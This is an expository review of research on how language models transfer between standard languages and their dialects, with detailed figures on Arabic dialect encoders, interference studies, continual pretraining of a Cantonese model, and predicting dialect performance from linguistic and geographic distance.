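Suppose an invented model has a single parameter w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on Egyptian text and (w − 3)² on Lebanese text. If it trains only on Egyptian, it ends at w = 1, with a loss of 0 on Egyptian. If it trains on equal amounts of both, it ends at w = 2, where the average loss is lowest, with a loss of 1 on each. If three quarters of the text is Egyptian, it ends at w = 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 on Egyptian and 2.25 on Lebanese.

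Shared training can harm a variety with plenty of text but still help one with little. With very little Lebanese text, training on it alone might end at a poor value such as w = 5, which gives a loss of 4 on new Lebanese sentences, compared with 2.25 for the shared model.

Real models have many millions of parameters and can use context. An encoder can learn that *arabiyya* means "car" in an Egyptian sentence and "Arabic" in an MSA one if it has enough parameters to store both uses and the other words show which variety the sentence is in. Interference should therefore shrink as models grow. Varieties also compete for vocabulary entries and training time. All the CAMeLBERT models use the same 30,000 word pieces, derived from the combined text of every variety.

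### Evidence from hundreds of languages

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in 252 languages. They trained 1,989 small generative models on one language each, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and 8,454 models on a target language plus ten others. The target language kept the same vocabulary in every model, so tokenization could not affect the comparison.

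Chang and colleagues expressed each result as an equivalent amount of text. If a multilingual model predicts a language as well as a model trained on 1.2 million tokens of that language alone, its score is 1.2 million tokens. For languages with 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages had the same effect as 33% more text in the original language in the largest models. Adding a billion had the same effect as only 22% more. For languages that already had a billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages was like deleting 63% of their own text, or 88% in the smallest models. They attribute the harm mainly to limited model capacity.

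A hundred million tokens in related languages helped small languages about as much as 330,000 tokens in the language itself. If the same rate applied to dialects, a developer with 1 million tokens of Lebanese would gain more from another million tokens of Lebanese than from a hundred million in other dialects. The rate is probably better for dialects, because the related languages in the study are not that similar. The four most similar to English were Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and German. Similarity in grammar also predicted the gains better than shared vocabulary or geography did, and Arabic dialects differ least in grammar.

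But they also found that languages with plenty of text lost slightly more when the added languages were similar to them than when they were dissimilar. The difference was statistically significant in only 7 of 12 comparisons, but it means that closeness doesn't protect a well-resourced variety from interference.

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, studied encoders, the type of model in the Arabic comparison. They trained a small two-layer encoder on each of 83 languages and on every possible pair, with a million sentences per language. Their measure of how language B affects language A is

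I(A, B) = (loss on A alone − loss on A with B) / loss on A alone

For example, if the loss on A is 2.0 when the model trains on A alone and 2.2 when it also trains on B, then I is (2.0 − 2.2) / 2.0 = −0.10, meaning the loss is 10% higher. The matrix is not symmetric. Adding Welsh to the training data raises the loss on other languages only slightly, but adding other languages raises the loss on Welsh a lot.

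Only one of the 6,806 values was positive, a slight gain for Bosnian from Croatian. These two are the closest thing in the study to dialects of one language, so the gain suggests that very close varieties can help each other, but Croatian did not gain from Bosnian. Serbian is about as close to both and gained from neither. Its text was in Cyrillic, and the Bosnian and Croatian texts were in Latin script. This fits the study's broader finding that languages with the same script interfere less, while belonging to the same family makes no clear difference.

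The training setup may partly explain why there were almost no gains. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a model with two languages probably saw about half as much of each as a model with one. Each language also had a million sentences, more than the languages that benefited in Chang and colleagues' study. The harm carries over to larger models. Among 24-layer encoders, a Greek-only model recognised the purpose of Greek requests with 45.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42.7% on average with two languages that the matrix rated as mild, and to 40.2% with two that it rated as harmful.

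Modern Standard Arabic was the only Arabic variety among the 83 languages, so the matrix doesn't show whether Arabic dialects interfere with one another.

### Do Arabic dialects interfere?

Khalak and colleagues think they do. The multi-dialect CAMeLBERT-DA usually trails the strongest Egyptian and Saudi models on their own dialects, although it was trained on more text. On Lebanese and Jordanian, the general models beat the dialect-specific ones. This resembles the pattern Chang and colleagues found, in which varieties with plenty of text lose and those with little gain.

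The Lebanese and Jordanian result can be explained without assuming transfer between varieties. The dialect-specific models were trained on only 3.6 and 2.6 million tokens, and almost any well-trained Arabic model would probably beat them. CAMeLBERT-DA was also trained on text in these dialects or very close ones, since at least five of its source collections are transcripts of Levantine speech.

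The Egyptian and Saudi result is more interesting but has several possible explanations, one of which is the amount of text in the dialect itself. CAMeLBERT-DA's 5.8 billion words of training text cover all dialects, and SaudiBERT's collection is almost half that size. If CAMeLBERT-DA was trained on less Saudi text than SaudiBERT, it could perform worse even without interference between dialects.

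The models also differ in the genre of their pretraining text and in their vocabulary. *EgyBERT* (Qarah, 2024) used 270 million words from tweets and 806 million from web forums on sport, health, politics and other topics. Its 75,000 vocabulary entries all come from this Egyptian text, while CAMeLBERT-DA has 30,000 for all varieties. *SaudiBERT* (Qarah, 2024) used 141 million tweets and 15.2 GB of forum text. Many of the sentiment tests use social media posts, which resemble this text and so favour both models.

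Qarah's results suggest that these differences account for much of EgyBERT's lead. EgyBERT averaged an F1 of 84.25 on ten Egyptian datasets, and MARBERTv2, an enlarged version of MARBERT, averaged 83.68. Qarah calls the improvement significant, but it is only 0.57 points. If mixing dialects seriously harmed performance on Egyptian, MARBERTv2 should be much further behind. EgyBERT could still be the more efficient choice, since it reaches a similar score with far less text.

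The best-controlled Arabic evidence comes from the CAMeLBERT experiment, which kept vocabulary and training steps the same for all models. On MSA tests the mixed model averaged 82.1, slightly below the MSA model's 83.4. On dialect tests it averaged 74.4, slightly above the multi-dialect model's 72.9. The mixed model divided the same million steps among three kinds of Arabic, so its lower MSA score could come from less training on MSA rather than from sharing a model with the dialects.

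A test that isolates interference would train three models: one on a fixed collection of Egyptian tweets, one on the same tweets plus tweets in other dialects, and one on the same tweets plus an equal amount of additional Egyptian text. All three would need the same architecture, the same vocabulary and the same number of passes over the original tweets. If the second model did worse than the first on Egyptian, the other dialects would be the cause. The third would show how much the extra training could help if the added text were Egyptian. Repeating the test with 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in Egyptian and in Moroccan, would show whether the amount of text a dialect needs depends on its distance from MSA.

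Khalak and colleagues call for such a comparison, with equal collection sizes and settings. The training would be manageable, since EgyBERT took 774 hours on an ordinary graphics card. Finding a billion tokens of Moroccan Arabic would probably be harder.

### The same amount of dialect text, different results

Most developers fine-tune an existing model on whatever dialect data they have instead of pretraining one for the dialect. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) measured how well this works for machine translation. They fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB and the University of Helsinki's much smaller OpusMT on Vernacular Malay, the everyday spoken form of Malay, and on Low German, from northern Germany. They tested 30 different amounts of data, with nine runs for each amount, combining three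 selections of sentences with three random starting points.

Equal amounts of data gave very different results. Vernacular Malay data improved NLLB only a little, while OpusMT improved steeply from the first examples. Low German data helped OpusMT translate into English, but its translations into Low German stayed poor. In some cases a small amount of data closed the gap completely. The amount that works for one model therefore doesn't predict how much another will need, and Kantharuban and colleagues found no external feature of a language that does.

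Kantharuban and colleagues also found that stronger translation systems often have larger dialect gaps. Two Mandarin varieties scored about the same with NLLB and OpusMT, but differed significantly with Google's translation system, which was better at Mandarin overall. The Finnish dialects clearly showed the same pattern. They conclude that more training data widens the gap.

This is true of the gap but not necessarily of the quality of the translations that dialect speakers get. If a weak system scored 20 on the standard and 18 on the dialect, and a strong one scored 45 and 35, the gap would grow from 2 points to 10, yet dialect speakers would get much better translations from the strong system. The systems compared also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. In speech recognition, by contrast, the system with the worst results, Whisper, varied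 most between dialects.

The kind of data mattered in speech recognition too. Bengali, Georgian and Tamil all have a formal written standard that differs considerably from everyday speech. Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned two recognisers on recordings of people reading sentences aloud in these languages. Recognition improved almost only for other scripted speech, and Whisper sometimes got worse at conversation, so adding data in the right language but the wrong variety can widen the gap between the two.

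### Continuing the pretraining of an existing model

Continual pretraining helped the Cantonese encoders most with word senses. It needs only unlabelled dialect text, which is easier to find than translations or labelled sentences. It also takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch, but the results vary, and the new training can degrade what the model learned earlier.

In *Parameter and Data Efficient Continual Pre-training for Robustness to Dialectal Variance* (2022), Sarkar, Lin and colleagues continued pretraining two small encoders on only 102,000 Egyptian Arabic sentences. One encoder had been trained from scratch on 326 million Arabic sentences, and the other had started as the multilingual mBERT and then been trained on the same sentences. Over eight tasks, most of them with dialect data, the Arabic-only model's average score rose from 68.99 to 72.94, while the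 multilingual model's rose only from 68.76 to 69.16.

More than half of the four-point gain comes from one task, rating the strength of sentiment in tweets. The score on that task rose from 51.65 to 69.72 after training on extra Egyptian text equal to about 0.03% of the original collection. A third encoder, which had a vocabulary built for Arabic and no additional Egyptian training, scored 74.37 on the same task. The extra Egyptian text made no difference in telling the dialects of different cities apart. No experiment added the same amount of MSA instead, which would have shown whether the gain had anything to do with Egyptian.

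A recent project on Cantonese used much larger models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The project had 784 million tokens of training data, compared with 35 billion for a similar project in Taiwan and 200 billion for one in Japanese.

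| Source | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Web pages in written Chinese | 27.5% |
| English text | 20.9% |
| Web fiction and creative writing | 17.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 12.5% |
| News and synthetic commentary | 8.4% |
| Web pages in Cantonese | 5.4% |
| Other | 8.3% |

Web pages in Cantonese made up only 5.4% of the collection, or 42 million tokens. Some of the fiction is also in Cantonese, and it is the only source of long, continuous Cantonese text. The team searched thirteen years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but found only 477,298 different Cantonese documents, of which 31,505 passed their quality filter. Much of the rest of the collection is about Hong Kong but in standard written Chinese, so a model learns more local knowledge than dialect from it.

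The English text is there to prevent forgetting. When a model trains only on new material, its parameters move away from the values that suited the old material, and it loses abilities. Mixing in text of the old kind, called replay, limits this. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also matters. The table gives the larger model's average score at three learning rates on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests about language, general knowledge and Hong Kong.

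| Larger model | Loss on the training text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before continual pretraining | 1.83 | 67.69 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 1.69 | 68.21 |
| Learning rate 0.000015 | 1.66 | 68.47 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 1.52 | 67.65 |

The model with the lowest training loss on the new text ended slightly below its starting score. A developer who selected by training loss, as is natural, would therefore have chosen the worst of these three models. Higher rates reduced general knowledge without improving results on Hong Kong culture. The best setting raised the score by only about 1%, compared with 3% for the smaller model. The larger model already predicted Cantonese text better before the extra training, so it had less to gain.

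Continual pretraining was also only a small part of the work. A base model only continues text, so the team needed several more stages to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. They first took the difference between the parameters of Alibaba's chat model and its base model and added it to their own model, which requires no training. They then fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers with reasoning in Cantonese.

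| Stage, larger model | Device-hours | Score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continual pretraining | 199 (TPU) | 68.5 |
| Adding the chat difference | 0 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 107 (GPU) | 61.9 |
| Preference training | 115 (GPU) | 64.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,256 (GPU) | 73.2 |

Fine-tuning on examples lowered the larger model's score by 12 points and the smaller one's by 20, for different reasons. No Cantonese examples of step-by-step reasoning existed, so the team machine-translated some, which were short. The larger model learned from them to reason at about a tenth of the length, and it often got stuck repeating itself. For the smaller model, the team had deliberately removed the reasoning from a quarter of the examples so that it could still answer without reasoning. The model then skipped the reasoning in almost two thirds of its answers. Most of the later computation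 went into reversing these losses.

The finished larger model scores 73.2, while Alibaba's unadapted chat model scores about 76.3 on the same tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adapted model, because the automatic marking is designed for answers that begin with the letter of the chosen option, and the later training made the model less likely to answer that way. The project also aimed to make the model reason and answer in Cantonese, which it does, but the tests don't measure this.

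## Distance from the standard: which dialects benefit most

Many dialects have even less usable text than Cantonese, so models for them depend heavily on transfer from the standard. As researchers generally expect, the dialects closest to the standard tend to gain most. But closeness can be measured by vocabulary, pronunciation, grammar or geography, and a dialect can be close to the standard on one measure and far from it on another.

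### Four kinds of distance

Lexical distance concerns vocabulary. The simplest measure is the share of words that two varieties have in common, such as the 37.5% that Muscat shares with MSA in the MADAR phrasebook. Kantharuban and colleagues compare word frequencies instead. They rank the 100 most frequent words in each variety's test data and compute

s = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a word's ranks in the two lists, and n is the number of words. A word missing from one list gets rank n + 1 there. Identical lists score 1. In an invented example with four words, two keep their ranks, one falls from rank 3 to rank 4, and the word at rank 4 is missing from the second list, so it gets rank 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so s is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

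The most frequent words in any language are mostly function words, such as "and", "this" and "not". Using only these words limits the influence of the text's topic, but it leaves out most content words, such as "breakfast" and "car". A dialect word with an unusual spelling also counts as missing, so the score reflects differences in spelling as well as vocabulary.

Spelling distance can be measured separately. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared 207 basic English words with their translations in many other languages. For each pair, they counted the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other, and divided by the largest possible count. English *nose* and German *Nase* differ in one letter out of four, so their distance is 0.25. Languages in different scripts are at the maximum distance of 1,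 so Algerian Arabic in Latin letters would be that far from MSA even where the words are the same.

Kantharuban and colleagues measured phonetic distance, or difference in pronunciation, using the first two formants of vowels, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract that largely determine which vowel a listener hears. They used ten recordings per dialect, with three vowels for Arabic and five for Spanish. They plotted each vowel by its first formant and the difference between the two formants, then averaged the distances between matching vowels in two dialects. They call these results preliminary. The method ignores consonants, so the Levantine glottal stop in place of MSA *q* adds nothing to the distance.

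Shim and Plank (2024), in *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?*, compared whole words in Italian dialects, using recordings of the same 20 words from each place. They used a speech model to turn each recording into a sequence of vectors. To allow for differences in speaking speed, they aligned each pair of sequences with dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of the recordings to find the alignment with the smallest total difference. The distance between two dialects is the average of these differences over the 20 words, adjusted for length.

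Structural distance concerns grammar. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) measures it using databases of grammatical features, including Grambank, which covers 195. The similarity of two languages is the share of features with the same value, counting only those the database records for both. Khalak and colleagues considered this approach unworkable for Arabic because no one has described the dialects in enough detail. They used CKA between models partly as a substitute, hoping it would capture grammar and meaning as well as vocabulary.

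Measuring geographic distance requires only a map. Neighbouring varieties in a dialect continuum resemble each other, so distance in kilometres can stand in for the other three kinds of distance. However, a standard language may have no location to measure from. Standard Italian comes from Tuscany, but Modern Standard Arabic belongs to no particular place.

### Vocabulary, sound, wealth and population

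Kantharuban and colleagues examined which properties of a dialect are associated with better performance. They tested three translation systems on 30 varieties (16 of them Arabic) of seven languages, and six speech recognisers on 33 dialects of seven languages. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. They then correlated each dialect's score, relative to the best-scoring variety of its language, with six properties.

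In the table, a positive number for translation and a negative number for speech recognition both mean better performance, because recognition scores count errors. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Property | Translation out of dialect | Translation into dialect | Single-language recognisers | Multilingual recognisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical similarity | 0.69* | 0.48* | −0.57* | −0.70* |
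| Phonetic similarity | not tested | not tested | −0.63* | −0.49* |
| GDP | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| GDP per person | 0.31* | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.44* |
| Population | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Human Development Index | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Lexical similarity is the only property clearly linked to performance in every column. A correlation of 0.69 or 0.70 means it accounts for about half of the variation between dialects. Wealth and population have weak or inconsistent links. Models translate slightly better from the dialects of richer countries, but multilingual recognisers do worse on them. The recognition result may be due to chance in which dialects were sampled. Google's newer recogniser makes more errors on Emirati and Omani, from two rich countries, than on Syrian, Jordanian or Palestinian, and among Spanish dialects it does worst on Puerto Rican.

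According to the paper's text, vocabulary matters more for translation into the dialect, but its table shows a higher correlation for translation out of it. The table contains the computed values, and its result is also more plausible. Google's system scores 22.1 when translating into MSA but below 5 when translating into 11 of the 15 Arabic dialects, probably because it mostly writes MSA whatever the target. Since nearly all the scores for translation into the dialects are close to zero, vocabulary has little variation to explain, whereas scores for translation out of the dialects range from 17.3 to 46.8.

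Kantharuban and colleagues compared each dialect with the best-scoring variety of its language, so these correlations don't strictly measure distance from the standard. The Arabic recordings included no MSA, so the reference for Arabic speech recognition was a dialect. If the calculation included the reference varieties, each would add a point with perfect similarity and a perfect relative score, exaggerating the correlation.

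A dialect's rank also depends on whether it is written or spoken. In translation out of the dialect, Omani scores highest of the 15 Arabic dialects with Google's system and OpusMT, and second highest with NLLB. In speech recognition, Google's newer recogniser gets 57.8% of words wrong in Omani telephone calls, the second-highest rate among eight Arabic dialects. The comparison is loose because the texts and calls come from different collections, but Omani could well be close to MSA in writing and less close in pronunciation.

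### Why Yemen stands in for MSA

According to Khalak and colleagues, the earlier paper *Similarities between Arabic Dialects* (Alsudais, Alotaibi and Alomary, 2022) used word overlap in the MADAR sentences to show that nearby dialects tend to be more alike, and that proximity sometimes matters more than national borders. That paper compared dialects with one another, so it didn't need a location for MSA. Khalak and colleagues had to assign MSA a location to test whether geography also explains transfer.

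Palestinian, Omani and Yemeni are all candidates for the dialect closest to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). *A Lexical Distance Study of Arabic Dialects* (Kwaik, Saad and colleagues, 2018) found Palestinian the closest, but it included no Gulf dialects. The MADAR phrasebook supports Omani, since the Muscat dialect shares the most vocabulary with MSA there. The evidence for Yemeni is indirect and rests on its similarity to Classical Arabic, the ancestor of MSA. Yemeni preserves many archaic forms, and *Lexical and Lexical-Semantic Comparisons of Classical Arabic and Dialects* (Abouzahr and Abouzahr, 2025) found it the closest modern dialect to Classical Arabic, though the paper attributed this partly to the size of its Yemeni text collection.

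Khalak and colleagues chose Yemen partly because it is close to Oman and the Gulf, and they describe the choice as operational rather than definitive. But the dialect closest to Classical Arabic need not be the closest to MSA. Muscat was the closest to MSA in the MADAR collection, which also includes Sana'a, the Yemeni capital.

Khalak and colleagues drew maps with Yemen marked by a star and a bubble for each dialect-specific model. On one set of maps, a bubble's size shows how well the model's vectors work on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) text in three probing tasks, and the bubbles shrink with distance from Yemen in all three. On the other set, it shows the model's CKA, a measure of representational similarity, with the MSA model. There the pattern appears mainly among the models with large pretraining collections. They conclude that proximity partly explains why transfer is uneven, though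 in their introduction they call it a strong predictor.

### Distance or data?

The evidence is weaker than that, because the maps show a visible pattern but the paper does not report a correlation between distance and score. None of the models is Yemeni, so the paper does not test whether the chosen location is the centre of the pattern.

The probing maps also measure transfer in the opposite direction, from dialect models to MSA, while a developer wants to know how well a model trained on MSA handles dialects. The two directions could well agree, since Blaschke and colleagues found that training on one language and testing on another usually gives about the same score as the reverse. In Arabic, however, a dialect model's score on MSA also depends on how much MSA remained in its training text. DarijaBERT's developers filtered MSA out, so the Moroccan model would have a disadvantage on MSA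 text regardless of geography.

The amount of pretraining text is an even bigger problem because it also falls with distance. The table compares the amount of text with the approximate straight-line distance from Sana'a to each country's capital.

| Model | Distance from Sana'a | Pretraining tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaudiBERT | 1,100 km | 2.7 billion |
| EgyBERT | 2,100 km | 1.07 billion |
| DziriBERT (Algerian) | 4,700 km | 20 million |
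| DarijaBERT (Moroccan) | 5,500 km | 100 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Saudi | 1,100 km | 45.4 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Omani | 1,750 km | 3.8 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Jordanian | 2,050 km | 2.6 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Egyptian | 2,100 km | 37.2 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Lebanese | 2,250 km | 3.6 million |
| AraRoBERTa, Algerian | 4,700 km | 1.9 million |

Ranking the top four models by their dialect's nearness to MSA gives the same order as ranking them by token count, except in the last two places. SaudiBERT and EgyBERT do best on MSA text and the two Maghrebi models do poorly, as either explanation would predict. A random ordering of four models would also put the two nearest ones on top one time in six.

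The AraRoBERTa models can be used to separate the distance and data explanations, because their token counts don't follow distance as closely. The Saudi and Egyptian models do better on MSA text than the others in the family. Distance and data clearly conflict only when the Omani and Egyptian models are compared. Oman borders Yemen and Egypt is farther away, but the Omani model had only about a tenth as much text as the Egyptian one and did worse.

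CKA scores don't fit the geographic pattern well either. DziriBERT ranks second, ahead of EgyBERT, although Algiers is more than twice as far from Sana'a as Cairo is. When each AraRoBERTa model processed its own variety, the Jordanian and Lebanese models were the most similar to the MSA model, and the Saudi and Omani models were the least similar. Distance from Yemen would give nearly the opposite order, and distance from Palestine would fit better. Khalak and colleagues attribute the lack of a geographic pattern among the AraRoBERTa models to their small training collections, but DziriBERT was trained on less text than the Saudi AraRoBERTa model.

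### A test with translation scores

Kantharuban and colleagues' translation scores can be used to test transfer from the standard language to its dialects, since the systems learned mainly from standard text and were scored on dialect text. One ranking orders the dialects by the distance of their capital from a candidate centre, and another orders them by their score for translation into English. The formula for s measures how well the two rankings agree. The table gives s for 14 dialects, excluding the centre's own dialect. A value near 1 means that nearer dialects have higher scores.

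| Centre | Google | NLLB | OpusMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sana'a (Yemeni) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Muscat (Omani) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Jerusalem (Palestinian) | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Geography therefore helps predict how well these systems read Arabic dialects, and Yemen works better than the other two candidates. This supports Khalak and colleagues' choice better than their own maps do.

Yemeni is not especially easy for the systems, though. It ranks sixth of the 15 dialects with Google's system, ninth with NLLB and fourth with OpusMT, and Omani, Sudanese and Saudi rank above it with all three. Those dialects are spoken around Yemen, which explains why Yemeni works as a centre. Tunisian and Moroccan are near the bottom with every system, and so is Algerian except with OpusMT. The texts might also account for part of the pattern, because they come from religious, media and speech sources,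 and a dialect whose test sentences are more formal would look closer to MSA than it is.

Test data can make a dialect look much closer to the standard than it is. Blaschke and colleagues excluded three Arabic varieties from a widely used collection of parallel sentences because the sentences for these varieties were almost identical to the Modern Standard Arabic ones. The three are Najdi (from central Saudi Arabia), Mesopotamian, and a Yemeni variety from Taiz and Aden.

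### Predicting scores across Italy

Italian dialects allow a finer test, because standard Italian comes from a particular region and researchers have recorded the dialects at hundreds of places. Shim and Plank took 15 sentences from each of 223 places in a spoken dialect atlas and had Whisper large-v3 transcribe the recordings into standard Italian, a task close to translation. They compared its output with the Italian originals and ten paraphrases of each, written by a language model so that other valid wordings would count as correct. Their main score, chrF, measures overlap in short sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending gets partial credit.

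Performance on Italian dialects fell as acoustic distance from the highest-scoring place, which is in Tuscany, increased (correlation −0.50 for chrF and −0.54 for BLEU). Shim and Plank interpret this as a bias towards dialects that resemble the standard. The highest-scoring place is only a substitute for the standard, but a reasonable one, since standard Italian developed from Tuscan.

The table shows the median chrF score for some of the dialect groups.

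| Group | Places | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuscan | 8 | 62.3 | 52.0–72.5 |
| Umbrian | 13 | 54.8 | 48.0–70.5 |
| Venetian | 31 | 41.8 | 31.5–57.7 |
| Sicilian | 12 | 41.3 | 34.6–45.6 |
| Lombard | 23 | 25.8 | 18.5–39.1 |
| Sardinian | 14 | 23.7 | 20.0–27.5 |

The order does not follow geographic distance from Tuscany. Lombardy is much closer to Tuscany than Sicily is, but its median is 15 points lower. The Sicilian recordings contain a lot of standard Italian, which may explain part of the difference. Scores also vary widely within groups. The best Venetian location scores higher than some Tuscan ones, so a single score for "Venetian" would mislead many of its speakers.

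Shim and Plank also tried to predict Whisper's scores in untested places from its scores in tested ones. Their simplest method copies the score of the nearest place. Another, inverse distance weighting, averages the surrounding scores and gives nearer places more weight. In an invented example, one place 10 km away scores 60 and another 20 km away scores 30. With weights of 1/10 and 1/20, the prediction is (60/10 + 30/20) / (1/10 + 1/20) = 50. A third method, regression kriging, estimates from the data how quickly scores become unrelated as distance grows, and also uses each place's acoustic distance from the highest-scoring one.

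| Method | Typical error, chrF | Typical error, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest place | 9.09 | 6.63 |
| Inverse distance weighting | 5.86 | 4.35 |
| Regression kriging | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The middle half of the places scored between 27.5 and 42.5 on chrF, so always guessing the average would probably give a typical error of about 11 points. Predicting each place's score from a weighted average of the surrounding scores cuts that error roughly in half. Adding acoustic distance through regression kriging improves the prediction by less than 0.2 points, presumably because the neighbours' scores already reflect how close the local dialects are to the standard. The test used only about 22 held-out places, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

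This kind of prediction works because neighbouring dialects get similar scores, so it needs scores from nearby places. It would work equally well if the highest-scoring region were far from the home of the standard. A developer who has tested a system in a few Moroccan cities could probably estimate its performance in the towns between them, but couldn't use the same method for Yemen.

### Across languages, the best predictor depends on the task

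Transfer can be tested on many more languages than dialects, and results across languages don't support any single measure of distance. Blaschke and colleagues trained systems on one language and tested them on others without further training, using 263 languages from 33 families. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, parsing and topic classification. For topic classification, they tried three kinds of input: counts of short character sequences, the same counts after converting all text to Latin letters, and vectors from mBERT.

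For each test language, they correlated the scores of systems trained on different languages with measures of how similar each training language is to the test language. They also calculated how many points a developer would lose by training on the language that a given measure ranks as most similar instead of the best one.

| Task | Strongest predictor | Correlation | Points lost with this predictor | Points lost with geography |
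| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing | Grammar | 0.57 | 7 | 13 |
| Parts of speech | Grammar | 0.37 | 10 | 15 |
| Topics, original script | Shared three-character sequences | 0.65 | 4 | 13 |
| Topics, Latin letters | Basic vocabulary | 0.61 | 7 | 11 |
| Topics, mBERT vectors | Shared characters | 0.27 | 12 | 10 |

Geography is never the strongest predictor, and choosing by it is usually much worse than choosing by the measure that suits the task. Even across languages, though, a developer who tried the three geographically nearest languages and kept the best would lose only 5 points on parsing.

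In topic classification with mBERT embeddings, no measure of distance was closely related to accuracy, which depended mainly on whether the training and test languages were in mBERT's pretraining data. Accuracy averaged 68% when both were and 33% when neither was. Distance is similarly less useful for predicting transfer to a dialect once a model has been trained on text in that dialect.

These results bear on dialects only indirectly, because Blaschke and colleagues compared several training languages for one test language, while research on dialects compares several test dialects for one standard. Blaschke and colleagues avoided comparing scores across test languages because some test sets are harder than others. Differences in test difficulty could also affect Kantharuban and colleagues' correlations, but using parallel Italian sentences largely avoids this problem.

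Geographic proximity should also predict similarity better among dialects of one language than among the world's languages. Neighbouring languages may be unrelated, as Basque and Spanish are, and across languages the correlation between proximity and similarity of basic vocabulary was only 0.36. Dialects of one language share an origin, and contact between neighbours keeps them alike.

### Arabic and its Semitic relatives

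If closeness between languages drives transfer, training on Arabic should help with Hebrew more than with Japanese. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using seven generative models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 4,800 multiple-choice reading questions in six Arabic dialects, then tested it on 100 questions in each of three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

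There was no evidence of transfer specific to Semitic languages. Five of the models gained at most 2.3 points on average, most of them because they were already good at the task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rose from 45.3% to 78.8%, but it gained 33 points on French and 29 on Japanese, compared with 44 on Hebrew and 22 on Amharic, which are Semitic. In a regression that accounted for each model's starting score, Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. Sharing a type of script with Arabic, as Hebrew does, made no clear difference.

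Haj Ahmed and colleagues think the fine-tuning mostly taught the models the format of the test. As evidence, they had the original models reason step by step before answering. GPT-OSS-120B gained 41.0 points from reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B gained 22.8, similar to their gains of 33.5 and 22.0 from fine-tuning, although reasoning adds no knowledge of Arabic. The models apparently understood the passages already but answered less accurately when they had to choose immediately.

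The evidence that the figure for Semitic languages is negative is weaker than the evidence that it is not positive. The regression treats 42 combinations of model and language as separate observations, but they come from only seven models. Amharic probably lowers the Semitic average, because six of the seven models scored 55% or less on it even after fine-tuning. The result is also weak evidence about pretraining, since all the models had presumably learned from text in these languages before the experiment.

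The experiment is still a useful warning for dialect research. If a model does better on Moroccan Arabic after training on labelled MSA examples, the gain may come from learning the task. Testing the same model on an unrelated language would show how much of the gain depends on the relationship between MSA and Moroccan Arabic, but studies of Arabic transfer rarely include such a test.

### What distance predicts within one language

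Within one language, distance from the standard helps to rank dialects by how well a system trained mainly on the standard will read or recognise them. Lexical similarity is the best-supported measure for text, and phonetic similarity also matters for speech. Geography can substitute for these measures where the dialects form a continuum, if we know where the standard is located or have scores from nearby places.

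A dialect's distance from the standard does not predict how large its performance gap will be, because the gap also depends on the system. When translating into English, Google's system scores 28.0 points lower on Moroccan Arabic than on Modern Standard Arabic, while NLLB scores only 8.7 points lower. Distance also poorly predicts how well a system writes a dialect, since most of the systems tested barely write dialect at all.

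Distance from the standard probably matters less once a model has enough text in the dialect. The closest evidence comes from languages rather than dialects. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 2, two older models, translate 1,000 English sentences into other languages and back. Translations through languages further from English lost more of the original, but the loss was smaller for languages with more training data. In their model of the results, one standard step up in training data reduced the effect of distance by about 40% for Llama 2 and about 12% for GPT-4. For GPT-4, they used the language shares of GPT-3's training data because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's.

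## Writing in dialect: does the standard variety crowd it out?

Translation systems that read Arabic dialects fairly well can barely write them. Chatbots show the same imbalance: when a user asks for something in Egyptian Arabic, the model fulfils the request but answers in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The model may be able to write Egyptian, but its training favours MSA answers. Alternatively, its knowledge of MSA may interfere with writing Egyptian, in which case transfer from the standard would help a model read a dialect but hinder it in writing one.

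### Dialect questions, standard answers

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, describe an attempt to chat with GPT-4o in Egyptian. An automatic measure of dialectness rated the model's second reply as pure MSA. In its fifth reply, the model offered, again in pure MSA, to continue in Egyptian. Only the seventh reply was Egyptian enough to satisfy the user.

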